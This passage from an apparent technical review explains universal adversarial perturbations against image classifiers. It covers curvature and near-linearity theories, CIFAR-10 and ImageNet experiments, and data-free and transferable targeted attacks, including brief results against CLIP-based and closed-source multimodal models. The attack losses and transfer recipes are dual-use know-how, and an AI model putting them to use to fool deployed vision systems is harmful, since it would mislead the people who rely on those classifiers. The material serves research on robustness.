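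A large upper bound does not prove that small perturbations are impossible, so this conclusion needs some care. The theorem's bound is loose even when the normals lie entirely in S. In that case, a random vector of length 40 already fools the classifier on 80% of images if the attacker can choose the vector's sign. An experiment that directly compares the flat model with a curved one provides stronger evidence against the flat model.

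### Boundaries that curve around the image

A person stands facing the wall of a round room with a radius of 50 metres, one metre from the wall. The shortest way to the wall is straight ahead. But if they turn left or right and walk in a straight line, they also reach it after about 10 metres, because the wall curves into their path. They would never reach a straight wall this way, and they would get further from a wall that curved away.

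A decision boundary has positive curvature where it bends towards the image, like the wall of a round room around a person inside. The shortest path to the boundary differs from image to image. But if the boundaries around many images are all close along one shared direction, a long enough step in that direction will cross them all. A universal perturbation is such a step. It need not resemble any image's shortest path and can be much longer, as the ImageNet perturbations were.

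The theorem for curved boundaries replaces the condition on normals with a condition on curvature. For an image x and a direction v in the subspace S, take the two-dimensional slice that contains both r(x) and v. In almost every image's case, for all but a share β of the directions in S, the boundary in this slice must curve around the image at least as tightly as a number κ specifies. A larger κ means a smaller room. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that some vector v then changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images, with length at most

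ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The second term is the distance to the boundary when moving perpendicular to r(x). The first term is an allowance for direction, since a random vector from S usually points slightly towards or away from the nearest part of the boundary, and one that points away must be longer to reach it. In a subspace with more dimensions, a random vector is more nearly perpendicular to r(x), so the allowance shrinks.

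The theorem for flat boundaries therefore gives a weaker guarantee when the normals spread over more dimensions, while the theorem for curved boundaries gives a stronger one when the subspace of positively curved directions is larger. The table gives the perturbation length that each formula guarantees is enough to fool 80% of images, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary, with ξ and β set to zero.

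| Boundary | Dimensions of the shared subspace | Curvature κ | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100 | none | 82 |
| Flat | 999 | none | 261 |
| Flat | 150,528 (the whole space) | none | about 3,200 |
| Curved | 100 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Curved | 100 | 0.01 | 31 |
| Curved | 100 | 0.001 | 246 |

Strong curvature permits very short perturbations, but when curvature is weak, the curved theorem's guarantee is worse than the flat theorem's for the same number of dimensions. The flat theorem gives a direction whose sign the attacker may have to choose for each image, whereas the curved theorem gives one fixed vector. In this respect, the curved theorem better explains the 2017 perturbations, which had a fixed sign. The curvature helps v and −v equally.

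### The test on CIFAR-10

To test whether real networks have such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for one in LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They took 100 training images and moved each to its nearest boundary point. At each point, they computed the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends in every direction along its surface. They averaged the 100 Hessians and kept the m directions with the largest average positive curvature. These directions span a subspace that the researchers call S_c.

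They then measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 validation images, along random directions in S_c. When m was small, the average curvature was strongly positive, so the boundary tended to curve along the same directions near new images as it did near the first 100. The boundary is almost flat in most directions.

Next they drew random vectors from S_c and used them as universal perturbations, with no further optimization. When m was small, these vectors fooled nearly 85% of validation images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images instead of 100. Random vectors from a subspace built from the normals, as in the CaffeNet experiment, fooled fewer images. This comparison is the best evidence for the curved model, because the network, the images and the random sampling were the same and only the choice of subspace differed.

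The researchers also checked whether universal perturbations from the 2017 algorithm follow directions in which the boundary is curved. They plotted slices of the boundary along these perturbations. For LeNet, and for CaffeNet on ImageNet, the slices curved strongly around the images, while slices along random directions were almost flat. The algorithm apparently found positively curved directions even though it uses no information about curvature.

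The test was easier than the ImageNet experiment because LeNet separated only ten classes and the vectors were longer relative to the random noise needed to fool most images (a fifth of its length, compared with a tenth for ImageNet). The evidence of curvature for ImageNet consists of plotted slices and does not include a fooling rate for random vectors from S_c.

### Retraining and transfer

The curvature subspace may explain why retraining VGG-F on ten fixed perturbations protected it so little. Ten perturbations span at most ten dimensions, so if the positively curved subspace has, say, 100, the network can learn to resist all ten and still have at least 90 dimensions in which an attacker can find another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues draw this conclusion from perturbations they sampled from S_c for CIFAR-10, which looked different from each other and had normalized inner products below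 0.1. They did not check whether the retrained VGG-F kept its old curved directions or acquired new ones.

Their explanation also fits the five GoogLeNet perturbations from the ImageNet experiment. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√m, or 0.1 in a 100-dimensional subspace. Perturbations from a common subspace of that size could therefore differ as much as the five did and still be much more alike than random vectors from the whole input space. If so, the remedy is to flatten the decision boundary along the whole subspace instead of training against individual vectors in it, and the researchers proposed adding a term to the training loss to do this.

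To see whether different networks share the subspace, they computed S_c separately for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN ("network in network"), and measured the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. An angle of zero means the two subspaces have a direction in common. The first few angles between the LeNet and NiN subspaces were very small, much smaller than those between two random subspaces. On ImageNet, the researchers computed S_c for CaffeNet and found that VGG-16's boundary usually curved around the image along a direction taken from that subspace.

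This partial overlap in directions would explain why universal perturbations often work, though less well, on networks other than the one used to compute them. LeNet and NiN, like the six ImageNet networks, share both their training data and a convolutional design, so the cause of the overlap remains open.

### Curvature or near-linearity?

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too nearly linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead attributed universal perturbations to large curvature of the decision boundaries. Later studies have mostly supported the near-linearity explanation, though they tested somewhat different attacks.

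Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the small change to the pixels that most disturbs a hidden layer, without using the decision boundary. To a first approximation, a change v alters the layer's output by Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 images and searched for the single v that made the combined change largest. The stacked matrix for one layer of VGG-19 would have needed about 30 terabytes, so they never wrote it out. Instead, they repeatedly multiplied a trial vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling it after each round, which turns the vector towards the direction that the layer amplifies most.

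With an ℓ∞ norm of 10, the best of these vectors fooled VGG-19 on 60% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. A vector computed from only 16 images still fooled VGG-19 on 56%. The 2017 algorithm needed about 3,000 images to reach similar rates, but with more images it reached 78% on the two VGG networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets used no second derivatives and no labels, so an attacker can compute a fairly strong universal perturbation from first derivatives alone. Their linear approximation covered only the layers up to the one they attacked, so the later layers may still contribute curvature to the final boundary.

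The best layers were usually near the input. Some of the perturbations resembled images that strongly activate edge-detecting units, and they added many new edges to the photographs. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts all of them. This could explain the shared directions, but they support it with visual comparisons and did not test it, for instance by removing the edge detectors.

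Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, developed a more general theory for classifiers with two classes. They had two complaints about the earlier one. Its curvature condition refers to the nearest boundary point of every input, which makes it hard to verify in practice, and it guarantees a universal perturbation only inside a subspace that aligns with the model's gradients across all inputs. Their replacement is a condition that others can measure on test data. Let η(x) be the gradient of the classifier's score at x, scaled to length 1. A subspace V is "adversarially viable" with parameters α and δ if

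P( the part of η(x) inside V has length at least α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the gradient is perpendicular to V, small steps within V do not change the score, and in a linear classifier neither do large ones. If a large part of the gradient lies in V, an attacker can follow that part to the boundary.

The natural candidate for V is the subspace spanned by the k leading directions of the gradients. These directions correspond to the top singular vectors in the CaffeNet experiment. Let s_k be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix, which is roughly the share of the gradients' squared length that these directions capture. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that V is viable with δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²) for any α below √s_k. If the leading directions capture 90% and α = 0.5, then δ is 0.13, so for at least 87% of inputs, the gradient's component in V is at least half as long as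 the gradient itself.

Given such a subspace and a score whose slope changes smoothly, they prove a lower bound on the fooling rate for perturbations up to length ε. The rate is at least the share of inputs whose estimated distance to the boundary is no more than αε/2, minus δ and minus the share of inputs where the gradient is weak. With α = 0.5 and ε = 8, the first term counts every input within an estimated distance of 2.

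In this theory the attacker may choose a different vector from V for each input, so a high fooling rate for a subspace of many dimensions is a weaker finding than a universal perturbation. The two are nearly the same when V has one dimension, though the attacker can still change the vector's length and sign for each input. In experiments on small networks, including a LeNet that classified handwritten digits as 0 or 8, one eigenvalue was much larger than the others. Vectors along the corresponding direction, which was computed from 1,000 examples, fooled a rapidly growing share of new inputs as the perturbations grew longer. With two classes, these networks thus behaved much like the linear example.

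Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the tests to ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 10,000 images with projected gradient descent, but allowed each perturbation to use only a random subset of the pixel values. The success rate dropped significantly only once the subset was smaller than about 10% of the total. In further experiments with other networks and norms, they found that the success rate depended almost entirely on a single quantity,

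ε · (dim V / d)^(1/q),

where q is 1 for an ℓ∞ limit and 2 for an ℓ2 limit. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs an ℓ2 budget 10 times as large, or an ℓ∞ budget 100 times as large, for the same success. The formula follows from a linear classifier with two classes, and Godfrey and colleagues take its close fit as support for the view that networks are locally linear.

They drew a new random subspace for each image and computed a new perturbation within it, so they did not test shared directions. Their formula is still a useful baseline. It implies that a perturbation restricted to a random subspace of 100 dimensions out of 150,528 would need an ℓ2 budget about 39 times as large as an unrestricted one. If a shared subspace of the same dimension needs a much smaller budget, the difference is due to its orientation.

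Local linearity and positive curvature can both be true, because they concern different distances. In the round room, after one metre of walking sideways the wall is a centimetre closer than a flat wall would be, but after ten metres it is a metre closer. An attack on a single image usually covers a short distance, where the flat approximation is good. A universal perturbation is more than ten times as long, so even slight curvature can matter. Dohmatob and colleagues report that the gradients of trained networks are nearly constant close to an input, which fits this reading. Confirming it would require measuring curvature in large networks over the full length of a universal perturbation.

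### Other accounts of high-dimensional space

Some explanations do not require shared directions. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if one class occupies a bounded region and its inputs are spread evenly through it, even a random direction can serve as a universal perturbation. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Shifting all the points of a 150,528-dimensional ball by 2% of the ball's radius, in any single direction, moves more than 99.9% of them outside it. But random noise of twice that relative size left most of CaffeNet's labels unchanged. Photographs evidently do not fill their class regions evenly, so little can be inferred from the theorem about the perturbations that attackers find in practice.

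*Multi-attacks* (2023) describes an attack in which a single perturbation changes the label of each image on a list to a different one chosen by the attacker. Such perturbations are easy to find by standard methods, and one perturbation can handle more images at higher resolutions. The paper attributes this to the roughly 10^100 class regions around each image, which allow one vector to move many images into their chosen classes by coincidence. That could explain success on the images used to compute the perturbation, but not why the 2017 perturbations worked equally well on 50,000 new photographs, because success on new images requires the images to have something in common.

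*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that, across many datasets and architectures, adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension rises. It leaves open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Recent attacks use shared subspaces. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) computes a universal direction for neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. It uses a matrix of averaged gradient products, similar to the one used in the CaffeNet experiment. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot see the target's gradients and therefore searches for perturbations in a small subspace learned in advance. The paper suggests that such subspaces transfer because models trained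 on natural images learn similar low-level features. Khrulkov and Oseledets gave a similar explanation in 2017.

### Why training might produce shared directions

The theorems about flat and curved boundaries assume that a network has a shared subspace. They show that this is enough for a universal perturbation to exist, but they do not explain why training would create such a subspace. Later mathematical work gives a reason why it would in a very simple kind of network.

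Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When gradient descent with very small steps trains such a network to separate two classes, the weights approach a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for making them as small as possible while every training example keeps a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

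Their worked example shows why small weights can be a weakness. It has 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 training examples, each 100 units along its own axis, half positive and half negative. One network has a separate unit for each example, whose threshold keeps it inactive unless the input is close to that example. No perturbation shorter than 50 units can change this network's classification of a training example.

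A second network halves all the weights and removes the thresholds. It gives the same scores on the training data with smaller weights, which training favours. But every example now sits exactly at the point where the other 9,999 units switch on. Adding a small amount of every negative example to a positive one makes all 5,000 negative units respond slightly. Each subtracts 0.0004 from the score, so together they subtract 2 and turn a score of 1 into −1. The same perturbation, which has length 2.8, works for every positive example.

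Vardi and colleagues prove a general version for training examples that are nearly perpendicular to each other. The universal direction is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, and the attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. The proof covers only datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions, but in experiments with random data the same direction worked on much larger datasets. It flipped every example on the margin, meaning those with close to the lowest score on the correct side, using a perturbation far shorter than the robust network would have required. These examples made up at least 92% of the data. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

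Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and larger datasets. Their data form k clusters, each with one label, whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Training produces a network that classifies new inputs correctly but has a universal adversarial direction, the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. If each label has a sizeable share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) in this direction fools the trained network, although a robust network exists that only perturbations of order √d can fool. With 100 clusters, the perturbation needed to fool the trained network is therefore about ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

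This direction depends on the data, not on the particular network, so the same perturbation works on every two-layer network that training might produce, whatever its width or starting weights. Universality and transfer therefore have a common cause. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a related mechanism, in which gradient descent leads each hidden unit to learn a weighted average of several useful features instead of a single one. Each unit then responds to changes in any of those features, even when only one is relevant to the input.

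These proofs cover two-layer networks with two classes and data that a linear classifier could separate almost perfectly, while CaffeNet has eight layers and sorts ImageNet images into a thousand classes. The universal direction must also be added with opposite signs for the two classes, as in the flat theorem. Training on such data therefore gives a reason for the shared normals in the CaffeNet experiment, but not for the positively curved subspace that let a single vector fool 85% of images on CIFAR-10.

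## Universal perturbations as class features

The theorems about flat and curved boundaries address whether a label changes but not which label replaces it, so they don't explain the dominant labels in the 2017 experiment. Two later groups started from the classes instead, and both concluded that a universal perturbation acts on a network much like a feature of some class.

### Directions that lead into a class

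Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, repeated the curvature analysis of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues separately for each class. For a given class, they averaged the Hessians at the boundary points nearest to images from other classes, then found the directions in which the average curvature is most positive, most negative and closest to zero.

A long enough step along a positively curved direction should move images from other classes into class c. Negative curvature means the boundary curves around the images inside c, so a step along a negatively curved direction should move them out of the class. Steps along flat directions should have no effect.

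The researchers tested this by adding increasing multiples of each direction to images and plotting the logit of c. One example uses the class "frog" in a network-in-network model trained on CIFAR-10. Adding the first direction, a mild pattern of diamond stripes, to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same happened with other images. A second direction made the network classify frogs as other animals or objects. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the share of images reclassified as the chosen class rose steadily with step size, while flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range of sizes.

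The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues therefore write the logit as an approximate sum,

f_c(x) ≈ G(s) + H(rest),

where s is the image's component along the direction and "rest" is everything perpendicular to it. Suppose that a step of 10 units adds 6 to the frog logit and leaves the other logits alone. Every image whose frog logit trails the highest one by less than 6 then becomes a frog, whatever else is in the picture. This also accounts for dominant labels. If each effective direction belongs to a class, an attacker who searches for any direction that fools many images will end up pushing them into particular classes.

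The curves were also roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the diamond stripes also made the network predict "frog", which could not happen in a linear classifier. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry comes from variation in contrast. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a network trained on photographs has to ignore the sign of many patterns. They note that networks trained on handwritten digits, where the contrast never flips, may lack the symmetry. If they are right, this gives a reason for positive curvature that the proofs about two-layer networks do not, since a logit that rises on both sides of an image makes the boundary curve around it. They did not test the suggestion, for example by training a network on photographs with fixed contrast.

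### The same directions carry the accuracy

Jetley and colleagues then asked whether networks rely on these directions to classify ordinary images. They projected each image onto the subspace spanned by a few directions per class, discarded the rest of the image, and measured accuracy. In many cases the network could make most of its decisions using a relatively small number of the most curved directions, while the flattest directions were far less useful.

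They also measured how much of an adversarial perturbation's length lay in each subspace. For DeepFool, the one-step gradient attack and the 2017 universal perturbations, much of the length lay in the subspaces that supported accurate classification. When they confined DeepFool to a subspace, it found small perturbations only in subspaces where a person could still recognize the projected photographs. Along the most curved directions, accuracy was almost the same on training and test images, so the vulnerable directions do not result from overfitting.

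These results bear on the dispute between the curvature and near-linearity explanations. Jetley and colleagues got the same pattern of accuracy when they replaced the curved directions with the top singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations, which contain only first-derivative information. This suggests that the steepest and most curved directions largely coincide, at least in these networks. A ReLU network's decision boundary is strictly made of flat pieces, so the measured curvature describes a smoothed version of it.

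If accuracy and vulnerability depend on the same directions, removing those directions should reduce both. The researchers tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet images. They shrank each image from 227 pixels a side and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. They then added DeepFool perturbations computed for the network without this step, at their original length or several times longer.

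| Pixels a side after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original length | 5 times the length | 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 120 | 51.8% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Shrinking images to 200 pixels stops two thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, but lengthening the perturbations restores most of their effect. Even at ten times their original length, they are only about 2% as long as an image. An attacker who knows about the resizing can do better still by computing the perturbation within the directions that resizing preserves.

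Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing these directions cannot improve robustness without reducing accuracy. The experiment supports this for a network with fixed weights, but it is weaker evidence about retraining, which can change the features a network relies on. For example, the class-wise training of Benz and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 network with little loss of accuracy.

### Comparing the logits of image, perturbation and sum

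A universal perturbation is itself an image, if a faint one, and a network will give it logits. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, used this to find out which of the two inputs determines the network's response to their sum. They fed the network the photograph a, the perturbation b and the sum c = a + b, and compared the three vectors of logits by their Pearson correlation,

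r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y).

The numerator is the covariance of the two vectors and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1, and doubling all the logits in a vector or adding the same amount to each does not change it.

Suppose a network with four classes outputs logits of (5, 1, 2, 0) for a photograph, (0, 1, 7, 0) for a perturbation and (1, 2, 15, 2) for the two images added together. The sum's logits have a correlation of 0.99 with the perturbation's and −0.07 with the photograph's. The perturbation dominates, and the network puts the sum in the third class, as it does the perturbation alone.

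To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and classified the sums with VGG-19. In 445 cases, VGG-19 gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time this was the photograph with the higher correlation. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower 0.27. In the other 555 cases, the sum got a third class, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.63 and 0.33. The measure therefore identifies the dominant input well when there is one, but more than half of the pairs had no dominant input.

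They then replaced the second photograph with noise or a perturbation. The table gives results from *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) for three photographs, each on a different network. In each cell, the first number is the sum's correlation with the photograph, and the second is its correlation with the added noise or perturbation.

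| Added to the photograph | Lorikeet, VGG-19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Input-specific, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Input-specific, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

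When a universal perturbation is added to a photograph, the classifier's logits follow the perturbation and are nearly unrelated to the photograph, although a person sees mainly the photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images behave like noise relative to them.

The perturbation also seems to do more than outweigh the photograph. If a network simply added two unrelated sets of logits, the squares of their correlations with the combined logits would add up to 1. A correlation of 0.95 with the perturbation would then leave 0.31 with the lorikeet photograph, but the measured value is 0.06. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that the perturbation corrupts the image's own features. It also indicates a limit to Jetley and colleagues' additive formula, which described steps along single directions in smaller networks.

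Input-specific perturbations work differently. The untargeted ones changed the label but left the logits almost unchanged overall, with correlations of at least 0.94 between the logits of the perturbed image and those of the photograph. The lorikeet became a macaw, the space shuttle an airliner and the water tower a beacon. Reordering the top few logits is enough to do this, and it barely affects a correlation over a thousand classes. The targeted ones disturbed the logits more, but the perturbation alone still did not produce logits much like those of the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues infer that an input-specific perturbation forms the target's features only in combination with its image. If so, the image and the perturbation violate the method's assumption that they are independent, and the correlations are harder to interpret here than for universal perturbations. Park, Wei and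 colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, also found that the two types differ in kind, with universal perturbations making less use of non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Where dominant labels come from

Three photographs are a small sample, but a follow-up by Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, reports similar results for the whole validation set. An untargeted perturbation for VGG-16 changed 97.4% of labels, and the network classified 90.1% of all the perturbed images as "brain coral". The average logits over the perturbed images ranked the classes in almost exactly the same order as the logits for the perturbation alone.

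They used the same network to test the conjecture that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. If brain coral took up most of the space, random noise should often change an image's label to brain coral. Noise of an unspecified strength changed 42.7% of the labels, but only 0.1% of images were relabeled as brain coral. The dominant label also depended on the training images. A perturbation computed from a single class of photographs worked nearly as well as one computed from all of them, and using a different class produced a different dominant label. Region size cannot explain this change, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never claimed it was the only factor. Class-linked directions could explain it if several are available and the training images determine which one the attacker finds.

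*FG-UAP* (2022) reports the same match for another attack. On every network it tested, the most common label among the perturbed images was the label the network gave the perturbation alone. Dominant classes also occur in audio. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) studied them in a classifier of spoken commands in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

In VGG-16, the photograph has more influence than the perturbation in the first few layers, but the perturbation has more in most of the later ones. Sun and colleagues' defence relies on activity being concentrated in fewer units. They interpret this concentration in the same way, as a sign that the perturbation's dominant features make the network's prediction certain at an earlier layer than usual.

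Some photographs resist universal perturbations. One picture of a pineapple kept its label under both a targeted and an untargeted perturbation, and its logits also dominated those of a jeep photograph when Zhang and colleagues added the two images together. Images that resist one universal perturbation tend to resist others. In the 2021 experiments, two perturbations computed separately for VGG-16 failed to change the predicted labels of 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 validation images, and 1,028 images were in both groups. About 34 would be expected in both if the groups were independent. The resistant images tended to contain more edges and repetitive patterns.

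### Training on unrelated photographs

If the photograph is only background, an attacker should not need photographs from the network's own training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2020 with targeted universal perturbations. For a target class t, the attacker lowers the loss

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x + v) − fₜ(x + v), −κ ),

averaged over small batches of images, and keeps v within an ℓ∞ norm of 10. The first term is the lead of the strongest rival class over the target. With κ = 10, the loss stops falling once the target leads by 10, so images that already have the target label by a wide margin no longer affect v. The researchers also treated the rival's logit as a constant when they computed the gradient. The attacker therefore only raises the target's logit and does not spend effort lowering others.

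They computed perturbations from ImageNet and three other collections: COCO and VOC, which are for object detection, and Places365, which contains photographs of scenes. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that received the target label, averaged over eight target classes.

| Source of photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
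| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Using unrelated photographs lowered the average rate by at most about seven percentage points, but the drop was much larger in a few cases. For the target "fig" on VGG-19, the rate was 74.4% with ImageNet photographs and 24.3% with Places365.

The choice of dataset mattered more when the attacker had few images. On VGG-16, with "sea lion" as the target, ten ImageNet images gave a targeted fooling rate of 66.0%, while ten from Places365 gave 0.7%. With a hundred images the rates were 78.7% and 53.1%, and with a thousand the difference disappeared.

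A perturbation can also reduce accuracy on classes that the attacker leaves out. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, computed one for a CIFAR-100 network from only five of its 100 classes. Accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those five classes and by 54 points on the other 95.

The 2017 algorithm did much worse with unrelated photographs. Its fooling rate on GoogLeNet fell from 78.9% to 28.2%, while the 2020 perturbations still reached 76.8% with COCO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need to exploit the curvature of the decision boundary, though the boundary may still curve along the perturbations their method finds.

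Two further tests count against a literal reading of "images behave like noise". The researchers computed perturbations for VGG-19 from plain white images and from random noise, again with "sea lion" as the target. The targeted fooling rates were 0.1% and 0.0%, compared with 74.8% for ImageNet photographs. VGG-19 classified the white-image perturbation alone as a sea lion, but the pattern failed when added to photographs. It classified the noise-trained perturbation as a zebra, probably because of its stripes. Evidently, an attacker needs training backgrounds that interfere with the perturbation as photographs do, so that only a robust pattern can succeed.

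The backgrounds need not show real objects. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used artificial jigsaw images that were locally smooth, like photographs, but mixed fine and coarse patterns. Untargeted perturbations computed from these had an average fooling rate of 84.1% on the same five networks, compared with 67.9% for Gaussian noise and 62.1% for flat images. More recently, Lee and colleagues used the content of the perturbation itself as training material. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) started from a uniform grey image, with a larger ℓ∞ limit of 16. Its targeted perturbations succeeded on up to 61.5% of images with VGG-16, but only 4.8% with Inception-v3.

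The same optimizer also improved the untargeted attack, for which Zhang and colleagues did use ImageNet photographs. Its fooling rates in 2020 were 96.2% on AlexNet, 88.9% on GoogLeNet, 94.3% on VGG-16, 95.0% on VGG-19 and 90.1% on ResNet-152. The average was 92.9%, about ten percentage points above the 2017 result at the same size limit.

### The target class rarely transfers

If a perturbation contains sea lion features for one network, other networks might also classify it as a sea lion. Zhang and colleagues used COCO photographs to compute a "sea lion" perturbation on each of the five networks, then tested it on the other four. Each row shows the network used to compute the perturbation. Each cell gives the share of images whose label was wrong, followed by the share labelled "sea lion".

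| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5% / 49.6% | 54.8% / 0.01% | 60.4% / 0.13% | 58.7% / 0.09% | 47.0% / 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3% / 0.02% | 75.5% / 62.1% | 50.5% / 0.17% | 48.8% / 0.14% | 34.9% / 0.34% |
| VGG-16 | 53.7% / 0.03% | 41.3% / 0.02% | 93.6% / 82.9% | 83.0% / 13.7% | 36.7% / 0.01% |
| VGG-19 | 53.7% / 0.02% | 39.8% / 0.02% | 83.4% / 44.5% | 92.5% / 75.6% | 35.4% / 0.01% |
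| ResNet-152 | 54.5% / 0.03% | 42.4% / 0.07% | 55.1% / 1.63% | 55.1% / 1.05% | 80.5% / 70.2% |

Untargeted fooling transferred between models at rates from 35% to 83%. The target class transferred only between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ by three layers, and it transferred much better in one direction than in the other. For every other pair, the targeted rate was below 2% and usually below 0.1%, which is about the share of ImageNet images that show sea lions.

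The features in these perturbations are thus specific to one network and its close relatives. All five networks learned the same classes from the same photographs, but the attack found no weakness for "sea lion" that they shared. The result also conflicts with a simple extension of the proofs by Frei and colleagues, in which one universal direction works on every trained network. Their networks have only two classes, so changing the label is the same as reaching a chosen class. On ImageNet, a perturbation can change the label without reaching the chosen class.

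Untargeted transfer does not have to involve class features. The perturbation that Zhang and colleagues trained on noise backgrounds for VGG-19 had no sea lion content, yet it changed 76.1% of AlexNet's labels, more than the one trained on COCO photographs. In 2021 they reduced the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3% by adding a plain, unoptimized checkerboard to images, at an ℓ∞ limit of about 25. Khrulkov and Oseledets had suspected in 2017 that networks are sensitive to strong repetitive textures, and this sensitivity could explain much of the untargeted transfer between networks.

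The same gap appears in newer systems. *MissClick* (2026) attacked two models that find the right place to click on a screen. Untargeted attacks transferred between them in 14% to 55% of cases, while targeted attacks transferred in only 2% to 9%.

Later attacks show, however, that targeted universal perturbations can transfer between very different networks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) computes them on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP gives each image and phrase an embedding, and the attacker looks for one perturbation that moves image embeddings in the direction from the embedding of the original class's name to that of the target's name. Random changes of scale, rotation and position during the search keep the perturbation from depending on details of CLIP. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers assigned the target label to up to 85.1% of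 images, although the attacker had used neither those classifiers nor their training data. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports targeted universal transfer to commercial models such as GPT-4o, with a success rate of 61.7% on new images.

Networks therefore do share some class-specific weaknesses, which the 2020 perturbations did not exploit. CLIP's much broader training may give it features that other networks also learn, or the random transformations may filter out patterns that only one network responds to. Xu and colleagues changed both the source model and the search method, so their success does not show which change matters more.

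## How much class information universal perturbations carry

If a universal perturbation contains features of its target class, a network should be able to learn something about the class from the perturbation alone. To test this, Park and colleagues (2021) trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the added perturbation, then tested them on ordinary photographs. The networks classified 74.5% of the photographs correctly when trained with input-specific perturbations and 23.2% when trained with universal ones. Guessing would give 10%.

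### Non-robust features

The experiment builds on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which attributes adversarial examples to faint patterns in photographs that people can't see but that predict the label. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor visible features such as ears and tails over these patterns.

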